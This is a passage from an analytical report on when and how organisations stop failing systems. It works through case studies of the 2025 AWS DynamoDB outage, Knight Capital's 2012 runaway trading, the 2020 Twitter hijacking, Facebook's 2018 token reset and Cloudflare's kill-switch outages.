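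Research in other industries also suggests that written authority is not enough. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that stopping work depended on conditions as well as on each worker's willingness. For example, workers worried about how others would react, and people could disagree about how dangerous a task was. A formal policy did help, because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping.

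Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that repair crews at a water utility were much less reluctant to stop work. During a three-month study, one researcher rode along with six crews and saw them stop work often, usually by handing the job to another crew. The crews found this easy when they could treat it as the best way to get the job done, and they did not think of it as a safety decision.

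Written procedures sometimes made the crews consider stopping but seldom made them stop. If one crew could not follow a rule at a site, the next crew would probably have the same trouble, so handing over the job would not make anyone safer. The researchers counted any job that a crew considered not finishing on schedule with its usual members, so many of these stops were much easier decisions than halting a dangerous operation.

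Employers often respond to reluctance by encouraging workers. A column in JPT, an oil-industry magazine, suggests giving them a wallet card to make them more confident. Havinga and colleagues recommend giving workers another way to complete the job that they can arrange themselves. They also note that some assertiveness courses in aviation made people more willing to challenge their superiors during training, but that the wider programmes had not been shown to improve safety.

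This evidence suggests that Amazon's agents are well placed to use their cord. They can offer the caller a refund or replacement, and stopping a sale helps them do their ordinary job instead of interrupting it. An engineer considering switching off part of a cloud service usually has no such substitute to offer customers.

AWS advises its customers to take a similar approach. *Escalation is encouraged* recommends an andon-style way of raising concerns, and recommends that managers accept that some will prove unfounded. *Team members are empowered to take action when outcomes are at risk* recommends letting staff act within a defined scope and seek direction beyond it. Removing one product falls easily within such a scope, but the decisions that AWS's engineers faced in October 2025 were much larger.

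### How automation disabled a database

The executive who brought the cord to Amazon regretted that software engineers could not yet stop the line when a defect appeared during development, so customers found the faults instead. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains a fault that customers found on the night of 19 October 2025 in DynamoDB, a database on which many companies and much of AWS itself depend.

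The fault was in the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that programs use to look up the addresses of a service's machines by name. An AWS program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive requests. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that plans are still applied if one copy fails.

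In AWS's Northern Virginia region, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. Because its check was now outdated, the delayed Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's routine clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in force.

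At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, a deletion left DynamoDB's address for the whole region with no machines behind it. The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The deletion also left the automation unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair the address entry by hand.

Engineers identified the cause at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had used temporary measures to repair some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery. They restored all the DNS information at 2:25, and customers could connect again by 2:40. By then the outage had spread far beyond the database. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported failures at the messaging service Signal, which was down for hours, and at Amazon's own video and music services.

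Customers could not open a support request during those three hours. The support site moved to another region, as AWS had intended, but a program that checks customers' accounts was returning invalid responses, which shut out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass this program if it failed to respond, but had not planned for invalid responses.

### What the engineers limited or switched off

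Repairing the database did not end the outage, because other automatic systems had fallen behind or begun acting on bad information. The first was EC2, which rents virtual machines to customers. Its management software must regularly renew a "lease" on every physical server, and it cannot place new virtual machines on a server whose lease has expired. The renewals relied on DynamoDB, so the leases had gradually expired while it was down.

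When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the rate of incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. The leases were back by 5:28. Google's engineers had solved a similar problem four months earlier by limiting how fast their own failed program could restart.

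New virtual machines could now start, but many had no network connection because another system was working through a backlog of settings. This disrupted the Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic across machines and removes any that fail a health check. Healthy machines that were not yet connected failed their checks, then passed, then failed again. The extra work slowed the checking system and triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that takes a whole group of data centres out of service when the group appears to be failing.

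The automatic failover, meant as a safeguard, was now taking healthy machines out of use. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled the failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy machines back into use and ended the connection errors. AWS did not explain why this took two hours and 44 minutes. Engineers may have spent the time finding the cause or deciding whether they could safely do without the failover.

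These were the main functions that engineers limited or disabled, with times in the Pacific zone on 20 October unless stated.

| Function | Intervention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting new EC2 machines | Requests throttled and some management machines restarted from 4:14 a.m. | Limits relaxed from 11:23 a.m.; normal at 1:50 p.m. |
| Replacing machines in Redshift, a data-analysis service | Backlog of replacement jobs held down from 6:45 a.m. | Backlog began to clear at 2:46 p.m.; last affected customers restored at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |
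| Background tasks in Lambda, which runs small programs on demand | Throttled after 7:04 a.m. to leave room for urgent requests | Backlog cleared by 2:15 p.m. |
| Load balancer failover | Disabled at 9:36 a.m. | Re-enabled at 2:09 p.m. |
| DynamoDB's DNS automation | Disabled worldwide; time not published | To stay off until AWS had fixed the race condition and added protections |

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began, and the original fault accounted for less than three of those hours.

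### One product or a whole region

An agent can withdraw a kettle from sale knowing little about how Amazon's website works, and a mistake harms only that kettle's seller. Disabling the load balancer's failover required much more knowledge. If a group of data centres had really failed between 9:36 a.m. and 2:09 p.m., failover would not have moved traffic away from it. The engineers had to judge that failover was doing more harm than the failures it was meant to handle. Whoever makes that decision, whatever their rank, needs to understand both systems.

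Switching off DynamoDB's DNS automation everywhere was an even broader step. AWS calls such automation crucial for adding capacity and coping with broken hardware, so staff presumably had to do that work another way. The stop does not look excessive, even though the fault had struck only one region and needed an unlikely sequence of events, because the same sequence elsewhere could have caused a similar outage. AWS did not say who approved the stop.

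A worldwide shutdown of automation, unlike an agent's decision to pull a product, becomes riskier the longer it lasts because staff have to keep doing the automation's work. It therefore needs a clear condition for restarting and someone with the authority to decide when AWS has met it. AWS published the condition but not the name or rank of the person who would decide.

AWS also promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A false alarm would then remove only some of the healthy machines, and engineers would have less reason to switch off the whole safeguard.

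## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes without a way to stop

For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm in Jersey City, bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered. The firm lost more than $460 million. The delayed stop is well documented because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the technical fault and the missing controls in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

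Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The system that failed was its order router, a program called SMARS. The router took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders, which it sent to stock exchanges and other trading venues. For a customer who wanted 10,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 1,000 shares each. It had to count the shares bought so that it would stop once the customer had all 10,000.

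### How a partial update revived old code

Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in SMARS, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The function could still send child orders, but it no longer stopped when the parent order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that tells a program which code to run. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

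Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The staged release, normally a good precaution, could not expose this mistake before orders for the new programme began to arrive.

The first of those orders came in before the market opened on 1 August. Starting at 8:01 a.m. Eastern time, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails before the 9:30 opening. The emails named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled".

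Nobody acted on the emails or used them to diagnose the fault later. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The word "disabled" may have made them seem unimportant, since the firm had abandoned the function nine years earlier. Unlike an alert to one of Google's on-call engineers, these emails went to a group in which nobody was responsible for answering them. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event.

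### From the opening bell to the stop

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not tell the router.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that large positions were building up at the opening in an internal account, the 33 Account. Employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Their analysis of total trading on the New York Stock Exchange shows roughly how the morning developed.

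| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | The warning emails begin |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens; trading in the first minute is 12% above the recent average |
| Third minute | Trading is 116% above average |
| Within minutes of opening | The exchange contacts Knight |
| 9:58 a.m. | Trading peaks, at six times greater than average |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Trading is close to average again |

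Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but not what was causing it. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring program, PMON, showed trades only after they had happened and did not raise alarms. It also did not display the account's limit, so the person watching had to know it. When trading was heavy, PMON became slow and inaccurate.

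The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started Power Peg too. The SEC did not give the time of this attempt or say who finally stopped the orders.

It was reasonable to suspect the new software, and a mistaken rollback often does little harm, as in the invented case. But Knight's previous version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders even if no one had found the cause.

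### What the delay cost

While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those companies. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

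In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight first put its loss at $440 million, which Popper (2012) described as about $10 million a minute. Wagner (2012) reported the later figure of $461.1 million in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute.

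That average is misleading because the trading was uneven. Volume on the exchange was only slightly raised in the first minute and peaked 28 minutes after the opening, so a stop at 9:35 would probably have prevented more of the loss than the average implies. The mistaken repair also spread the fault to more servers, which may have made each later minute more expensive.

When the orders stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and its loss on them depended on the prices at which it could close them. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount. An earlier stop would have left Knight with less to sell, but it could not have cancelled the trades Knight had already made.

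The damage to Knight grew faster than the amount it lost. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it carried on as before. The loss in August 2012 put its survival in doubt. Knight's own shares fell 75% in two days, according to Rexrode (2012) in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, and some financial institutions stopped trading with the firm. Knight also took a $143 million charge for its weakened brand and competitive position.

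### What Knight was missing

The most important missing control was a limit that stopped orders automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The firm's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second on average. The account would have passed its limit in less than a second at that rate, or in about eight seconds at a tenth of it.

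Certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded limits tied to their profits and losses. The router had a price limit, but it did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. A check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been more useful, because a few hundred orders were turning into millions.

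Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. The SEC said Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A rule might have required them to disconnect the router if they could not explain a breach of the account's limit within one minute. Without such a rule, they had to decide under pressure whether to keep looking for the fault.

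It is less clear whether anyone had the authority to disconnect the router. The SEC did not identify a person with that responsibility, and Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find and repair the fault. The senior staff who saw the positions may have had the authority to order a stop without realising that they should. If Knight had named one person in advance, it would have been clear who should give the order.

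That person would also have needed a working control. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight usually had a simple command to halt trading at once, and Knight's own employees were asking where theirs was. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router if it behaved abnormally. In a review the year before, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

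Knight could probably have stopped the orders within a few minutes if it had had a written shutdown rule, a named person authorized to apply it, and a tested switch. Stopping them within seconds would have required an automatic limit.

### The law before and after

US law already required such limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with all of it by the end of November 2011. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to reject certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear to be mistakes, such as duplicates or orders of an abnormal price or size.

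In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explained why these checks had to come before the trade. Its example was a faulty program that placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A functioning capital threshold would have had much the same effect at Knight as a kill switch, which the rule does not mention.

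The rule also requires a yearly review and a certificate of compliance from the chief executive. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, but because of a drafting error, its chief executive certified in March 2012 only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The firm later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight had not installed a proper limit, even though the risk of such a loss was a far stronger financial reason to do so than the penalty.

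Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. The requirement has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which Knight's staff struggled to do.

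The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps supervise these markets, clarified the requirement in *Kill functionality* (2017). A firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button connected to every system, provided that one decision can withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, at once.

Article 12 alone would not have saved Knight. It covers only orders that have not yet become trades, and Knight was completing about 1,500 trades a second. The router would have kept sending new orders after each cancellation unless someone also shut it down. Other parts of the regulation require firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and a policy for using the kill functionality, and to test these arrangements every year. They also require the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off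 until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Firms' controls still vary despite the rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how trading firms followed the British version of the rules in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found significant variation among ten firms and weaknesses in governance, testing and deployment, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. In the EU, ESMA (2026) issued guidance for national supervisors on areas where supervisors' practices had diverged, including pre-trade checks.

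### Automatic limits and online services

An automatic limit works without anyone having to notice a problem, find its cause or persuade a colleague to act. Escalation at Knight worked only in that senior staff and the exchange knew about the trouble within minutes, but the orders continued. A limit on the firm's total position would have applied regardless of what had gone wrong inside the router. Managers can also set the threshold before an emergency, as with Google's automatic shutdowns for overheating.

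A badly chosen limit can interrupt legitimate business, just as an automatic safeguard in Amazon's load balancers removed healthy machines. European rules therefore let a firm override a blocked order for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. After the automatic stop, risk management staff must check the override request and a designated person must authorise it.

Online services cannot always copy this approach, because their harms are harder to measure. Knight could have measured its exposure in dollars, second by second. If downloads from a file-storage company triple, an intruder may be stealing files or a customer may have shared a popular video. A download limit would stop both, and a patient thief could stay below it.

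A sudden shutdown also does less harm to a broker's customers than to an online service's users. TD Ameritrade, which sent its clients' orders to Knight, described the firm as one of many places it could send them. But people who keep their only copy of a file with an online service cannot get it from a competitor during a shutdown.

Trading firms also have an outside safeguard. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself, or if erroneous duplicates appear. A hosting company could perhaps disconnect an online service from the internet, but would rarely know enough about the service's software to stop only the faulty part.

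## Twitter, 2020: silencing verified accounts to contain an attack

On 15 July 2020, attackers were posting from the Twitter accounts of politicians, celebrities and companies. Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who left a faulty system running while they looked for the cause, Twitter stopped many verified accounts from posting. These were accounts whose owners' identities it had confirmed, and many of them had not been attacked. The block lasted about two hours and twenty minutes, during which some weather offices could not post tornado warnings in the usual way.

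Twitter described its response in *An update on our security incident* (2020). The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises cryptocurrency firms in the state, published the results of its own investigation that October. BTW Media's *The console behind the public conversation* draws on both to reconstruct the incident in detail.

### From the first hijacked posts to the restriction

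The attackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department, and tricked some of them into giving up logins that led to the tools support staff use to manage accounts. The tools let them change the email address on an account, reset its password and log in as its owner. They first tried to sell short usernames, which collectors prize. Later they used well-known accounts to promise that anyone who sent bitcoin would get double back.

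The times below are Eastern.

| Time on 15 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just before 2:00 p.m. | Hijacked accounts with short names post pictures of an internal Twitter tool |
| 2:16 p.m. | The attackers start asking for bitcoin in private messages from a cryptocurrency trader's account |
| 3:18 p.m. | They begin taking over cryptocurrency companies' accounts; Twitter's responders are already investigating suspicious calls and logins |
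| 4:17 p.m. | Scam posts begin on the accounts of politicians, celebrities and large companies |
| 5:45 p.m. | Twitter publicly acknowledges the incident |
| 6:05 p.m. | The last of the scam posts from these prominent accounts |
| 6:18 p.m. | Twitter begins blocking many verified accounts from posting or changing passwords |
| 8:41 p.m. | Twitter says most accounts can post again |

The attackers targeted 130 accounts. They posted from 45 of them, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the full data archives of seven. The regulator put the theft at about $118,000 in bitcoin, but the victims may have lost less. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, thought about $20,000 of the money received had probably come from the attackers themselves, to make the scheme look popular.

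By the time Twitter restricted accounts, its responders had been investigating for at least three hours and pictures of the internal tool had been public for more than four. Twitter's statement that it acted shortly after becoming aware of the attack understates that delay. Some employees had also reported the fraudulent calls to an internal fraud team, according to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*. A few suspicious logins might have justified a more limited response, though not silencing thousands of innocent users.

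### Who ordered it

Twitter credited its incident response team with cutting off employees' access to internal systems. About the restriction on users, it wrote only that "we" had taken preemptive measures. It did not say who ordered or lifted the restriction. It also did not mention whether executives took part, though many companies would expect an executive to approve a step that silenced elected officials and major businesses.

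Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time of the attack. Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020) lists a lack of leadership among the weaknesses that the regulator examined. The vacancy may have slowed the response because nobody clearly owned the decision, or sped it up by removing a layer of approval. The published reports do not show whether it affected the restriction on verified accounts, or how.

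They also do not explain the three hours. BTW Media points out that outsiders still do not know which alerts went off, who saw them, or why the attackers' actions continued. The responders could have spent the time working out what was happening, arguing about what to do, or waiting for permission.

### What the restriction cost

The best-documented disruption was to the US National Weather Service. Its office in Lincoln, Illinois, had a verified account with more than 17,000 followers. WGLT's *Twitter Hack Response Takes Out Weather Service Account During Tornado Scare* reports that the account posted nothing of its own from 4:49 to 7:38 p.m. Central time, although tornado watches and warnings were in force in McLean County and people reported seeing tornadoes there. The restriction began half an hour into that gap. Weather Service accounts elsewhere in Illinois and in Missouri also stopped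 posting, according to HSToday.

In The Daily Beast's *Twitter Lockdown Blocked Illinois National Weather Service From Sending Vital Updates*, Chris Miller, a meteorologist at the Lincoln office, said that people who relied on Twitter alone would miss the warning, which could put them in danger. The office still had its website and Facebook page. The regional headquarters in Kansas City noticed that Twitter had blocked only original posts and told the office to repost warnings from another Weather Service account. Neither WGLT nor The Daily Beast reported that anyone was hurt because of a missing post.

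Other users waited longer because Twitter had locked accounts whose passwords had changed recently. Wagner (2020) reported in *Hackers didn’t access user passwords, Twitter says* that some people who had changed theirs in the previous 30 days were still locked out the next day. Twitter had restored most of these accounts by 17 July. At the end of the month, it was still limiting employees' access to internal tools, so it was slower to help locked-out users and review reported posts.

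The restart was well designed. According to Forkast, Twitter let verified accounts post again but kept password resets locked. This restored what most people wanted while still blocking the attackers, who needed a reset to capture another account.

### Narrower stops

At the peak of the attack, several scam posts appeared every second from different accounts, and anyone could find them by searching for the bitcoin address, according to ISACA's *The Twitter Hack*. Twitter could have blocked posts containing that address and inconvenienced almost nobody, but the attackers could have switched to a new address within minutes. The filter also would not have stopped them from posting something much worse than a scam. In 2013 someone hijacked the Associated Press's account and reported an explosion at the White House, and the stock market briefly fell.

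Coinbase, Square, Gemini and Bitstamp blocked the attackers' addresses, which stopped their customers from sending about $1.35 million, more than eleven times what the attackers stole. At 6:59 p.m. the regulator told every cryptocurrency firm it supervised to block the addresses too. The attackers still controlled the Twitter accounts.

Cutting off the support tools was the most promising way to stop the attack early. It would have prevented new takeovers without silencing any users, though the attackers would have kept control of accounts they had already taken. Customer support would have slowed, but Twitter accepted that for weeks afterwards anyway. The pictures posted just before 2:00 p.m. were good evidence that an outsider could see one of these tools, and the attackers went on capturing accounts until at least 4:12. Twitter revoked employees' access at some point but did not publish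 the time. It also kept some details of its response secret so that future attackers could not use them.

Twitter could have dealt with those by locking every account whose password or email address had recently changed, and it did lock the ones with recent password changes. In hindsight, this lock, a freeze on password changes and the loss of the support tools might together have been enough, because the attackers had reset the password of each of the 45 accounts they posted from. The Lincoln weather office could then have kept posting, unless it had just changed its own password.

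But Twitter did not announce that finding until three days later. At 6:18 p.m. its responders did not know which employees' logins or which tools they could trust, so they could not rule out that the attackers had another way to post. The last scam post from a prominent account had gone out 13 minutes earlier, but the responders could not know it was the last. The narrower measures might already have worked, or the attackers might have been choosing their next target. Given what the responders knew, the restriction was defensible. Leaving the attackers able to take over accounts for two hours after the pictures appeared is harder to defend.

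Blocking verified accounts was also only partly suited to the attack. A false post from a president or a bank could do far more damage than one from an unknown user, so it made sense to block the most influential accounts. But verification did not indicate which accounts the attackers had reached, and none of the seven accounts whose archives they downloaded was verified. Twitter protected that data with a separate, much narrower measure, switching off the download tool on the afternoon of the attack, according to Saving Journalism's *Revisiting the Twitter Hack*.

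An exemption for emergency services would have reduced the harm further, but responders would have struggled to create one during the attack. They would have needed a list of these accounts and some assurance that nobody had hijacked them, since a false tornado warning is also dangerous. BTW Media suggests that platforms prepare a separately protected way for these accounts to post.

### Facebook's reset of 90 million logins

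Facebook had made a similar choice in September 2018, with a better idea of who was at risk than Twitter had. Attackers were stealing access tokens, which keep people logged in without retyping a password. Anyone with a token could use the account as if they were its owner.

The flaw was in "View As", a feature that showed users how their profile looked to someone else. Rosen (2018) explained in *Security Update* that three bugs combined to cause it. "View As" wrongly displayed a tool for uploading videos, the tool wrongly created an access token, and the token belonged to the person being looked up instead of the viewer. An attacker could copy the token from the page, log in as that person and do the same to that person's friends.

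Facebook noticed unusual activity that had begun on 14 September and recognised it as an attack on the 25th. By the evening of the 27th it had fixed the flaw and begun cancelling tokens. It cancelled the tokens of almost 50 million accounts that it believed the attackers had exploited, then those of another 40 million that someone had looked up through "View As" in the past year. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told reporters in a call published by Facebook (2018) that the company had no evidence of anyone compromising those additional accounts.

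About 90 million people therefore had to log in again, both to Facebook and to other apps that used its login. They did not have to change their passwords. Two weeks later, *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018) cut the company's estimate of stolen tokens from 50 million to about 30 million, so some 60 million people had logged in again unnecessarily. If each login took a minute, the total was a million hours, though each person lost little time. To reset fewer accounts, Facebook would have had to know on 27 September what it learned by 12 October. Waiting for that information would have left the stolen tokens working.

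The reset was broader than necessary, and late. Facebook took eleven days to recognise the attack and two more to stop it. Facebook was right to fix the flaw before cancelling tokens, since the attackers could otherwise have stolen new ones. But switching off "View As" on the 25th would have prevented further theft during the repair, and Facebook appears to have switched it off only afterwards. It did not explain the delay, but it may have worried about alerting the attackers. Google warns against taking systems offline too early for the same reason.

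Facebook's chief security officer had recently left too, and the company had moved its security staff into its product teams. When a reporter asked whether this had affected the response, Rosen said that, if anything, it had helped Facebook find and fix the problem faster, but he offered no comparison to support this.

### When to stop more than the known damage

Early counts of the damage can be too high or too low. Facebook's first figure was too high by about 20 million, while a count of the accounts posting scams on Twitter would have missed most of the 130 that the attackers targeted. Responders who block only the accounts they know about are therefore assuming that their first count is complete, usually while the attacker is still targeting more accounts.

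A better test is to compare the harm of stopping a safe account with the harm of missing a compromised one. At Facebook, the first mistake meant that someone had to log in again, while the second could give an attacker control of the account. If the second is a thousand times worse, resetting an account is worthwhile when there is more than a one in a thousand chance that the attacker has its token. Facebook therefore needed only a plausible way for the attackers to have reached the extra 40 million accounts, which the "View As" look-ups provided, rather than evidence that each account was compromised.

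The same comparison gives mixed results for Twitter, because the block harmed some users far more than others. It was clearly worthwhile for a celebrity, who lost very little by not posting for two hours but whose account could have spread a false message to millions of people. For a weather office during a tornado warning, being unable to post was dangerous, so the case for blocking its account depended on how likely a hijacking was and how well the office could reach people by other means. The office could still repost warnings, which made the block easier to justify, though Twitter gave no sign that it had left reposting available for emergencies.

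How long a stop lasts also depends on who can end it. Facebook's users only had to enter a password, so even a very broad reset was over quickly for most people. Twitter's users had to wait for the company to restore their access, and the National Weather Service's headquarters had to ask Twitter for access during the storm.

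## Cloudflare: when the kill switch works and when it causes the outage

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that receive visitors' requests to websites, filter out attacks, and then either answer from a stored copy or fetch the page from the website's own machines. About a fifth of the world's web traffic passes through the company, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026), and La Nación's *Cloudflare tiene problemas de funcionamiento que afectan a media internet* reports that the network spans 330 cities. When Cloudflare's servers fail, visitors get an error page even if the website is working.

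Cloudflare can change a setting on all of these servers within seconds, which lets it block a new kind of attack everywhere at once. Its engineers can switch off a faulty component worldwide just as quickly, but they can also break much of the network by mistake. A kill switch ended a global outage in 2019, and another caused one in 2025. Most public information about both outages comes from Cloudflare's own reports.

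### July 2019: switching off the firewall

On 2 July 2019 Cloudflare released a new rule for its web application firewall, which checks requests for signs of known attacks. The rule was on trial, so it examined real traffic without blocking any, but it still overwhelmed the servers. Graham-Cumming (2019), then the company's chief technology officer, explains why in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

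The rule searched each request for a pattern that included "anything, followed by anything, followed by an equals sign". When one attempt to match the pattern fails, the program tries another way of dividing the text. Checking "x=x" took 23 steps, while checking "x=" followed by twenty x's took 555. Real requests are often much longer, and the searches soon used nearly all the processing power that Cloudflare had for web traffic. Engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against this a few weeks earlier, and their tests did not measure how much processing a rule needed.

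Traffic through the network fell by as much as 82%, according to The Register (2019). SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly knocks parts of the web offline* (2019) recorded that users reported errors at Pinterest, BuzzFeed and Dropbox, and that the cryptocurrency site Coindesk briefly showed wrong bitcoin prices.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:42 | The rule goes out to the whole network |
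| 13:45 | The first alert reaches on-call staff |
| 14:00 | Staff identify the firewall as the cause |
| 14:02 | They propose disabling it worldwide |
| 14:07 | A team member disables it |
| 14:09 | Traffic returns to normal levels |
| 14:52 | The firewall is back on everywhere |

Eighteen of the 27 minutes passed before anyone knew which component was at fault. According to TechCentral, chief executive Matthew Prince said the company had first mistaken the failure for an attack, which "wasted precious minutes".

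Getting permission seems to have taken almost no time. The on-call engineers had immediately declared an incident of the highest severity and called in engineering leaders, many of whom were in the same London building. When someone proposed the worldwide stop, the whole team looked at Graham-Cumming. He did not explain whether the company's rules required his approval or the engineers just wanted it for such a large step.

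Cloudflare's staff spent the next five minutes trying to reach the controls. They used Access, one of the company's own products, to log in to their internal control panel, but the outage had taken Access down. To get to other internal tools, they needed a bypass they had rarely used. A security feature had also disabled some employees' logins because those employees did not use the control panel often enough. That feature is sensible on an ordinary day, but it tends to lock out people who need the panel only in emergencies.

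Once someone could use the kill switch, it worked within two minutes, whereas Google's red button in 2025 took up to 15 minutes to distribute. The kill switch was also faster than a rollback, because Cloudflare's rollback plan required building the entire firewall twice.

### What customers lost while the firewall was off

Websites behind Cloudflare went without the firewall's protection for 45 minutes. The firewall blocks attempts to exploit flaws in a site's software, including cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in its visitors' browsers. Two months earlier, Cloudflare had used a firewall rule to protect customers from a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Any customer still relying on that rule instead of updating SharePoint was exposed again. Cloudflare's other protections stayed on, and Graham-Cumming did not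 mention any attacks that got through.

The stop was worth it for most customers, because they had been losing most of their visitors and a website can usually survive 45 minutes without one of its defences. A hospital with an unrepaired flaw in its patient portal might have preferred to stay offline, but the kill switch applied to everyone. Customers could not choose for themselves during the outage because Cloudflare's customer dashboard ran through the same failing network.

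Before turning the firewall back on, staff moved paying customers' traffic away from one city and used some of the remaining traffic there to check that the new rule had caused the failure and that removing it had fixed the problem. This left customers without the firewall's protection for 43 minutes after traffic recovered, but turning it back on with the fault still in it could have taken the network down again.

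### November 2025: searching for an attacker

Cloudflare's next outage on that scale began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to Bot Management, which scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program. The scoring depends on a file listing the traits, or "features", that the software examines.

A database query produced a new copy of the file every five minutes. After the permissions change, the query began returning duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software normally used about 60 features and could accept at most 200. The bad file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of ignoring the file.

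The errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault. Only part of the database had received the permissions change, so a good file sometimes replaced a bad one and the network briefly recovered. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's machines, then failed by coincidence. Staff had recently seen a series of very large attacks, and some suspected that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

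They also concentrated on a symptom. Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare products use, was the first service to show trouble, and from 11:32 to 13:05 the team tried to revive it by redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts. These measures might have helped against an attack or an overload but had no effect on the bad file. At 13:05 staff reduced the damage by moving Workers KV and Access to an older version of the traffic-handling software, where the fault was less severe.

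The right response was to stop distributing the Bot Management file and restore an earlier copy. Staff did not stop distribution until 14:24, almost three hours after customers began seeing errors. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

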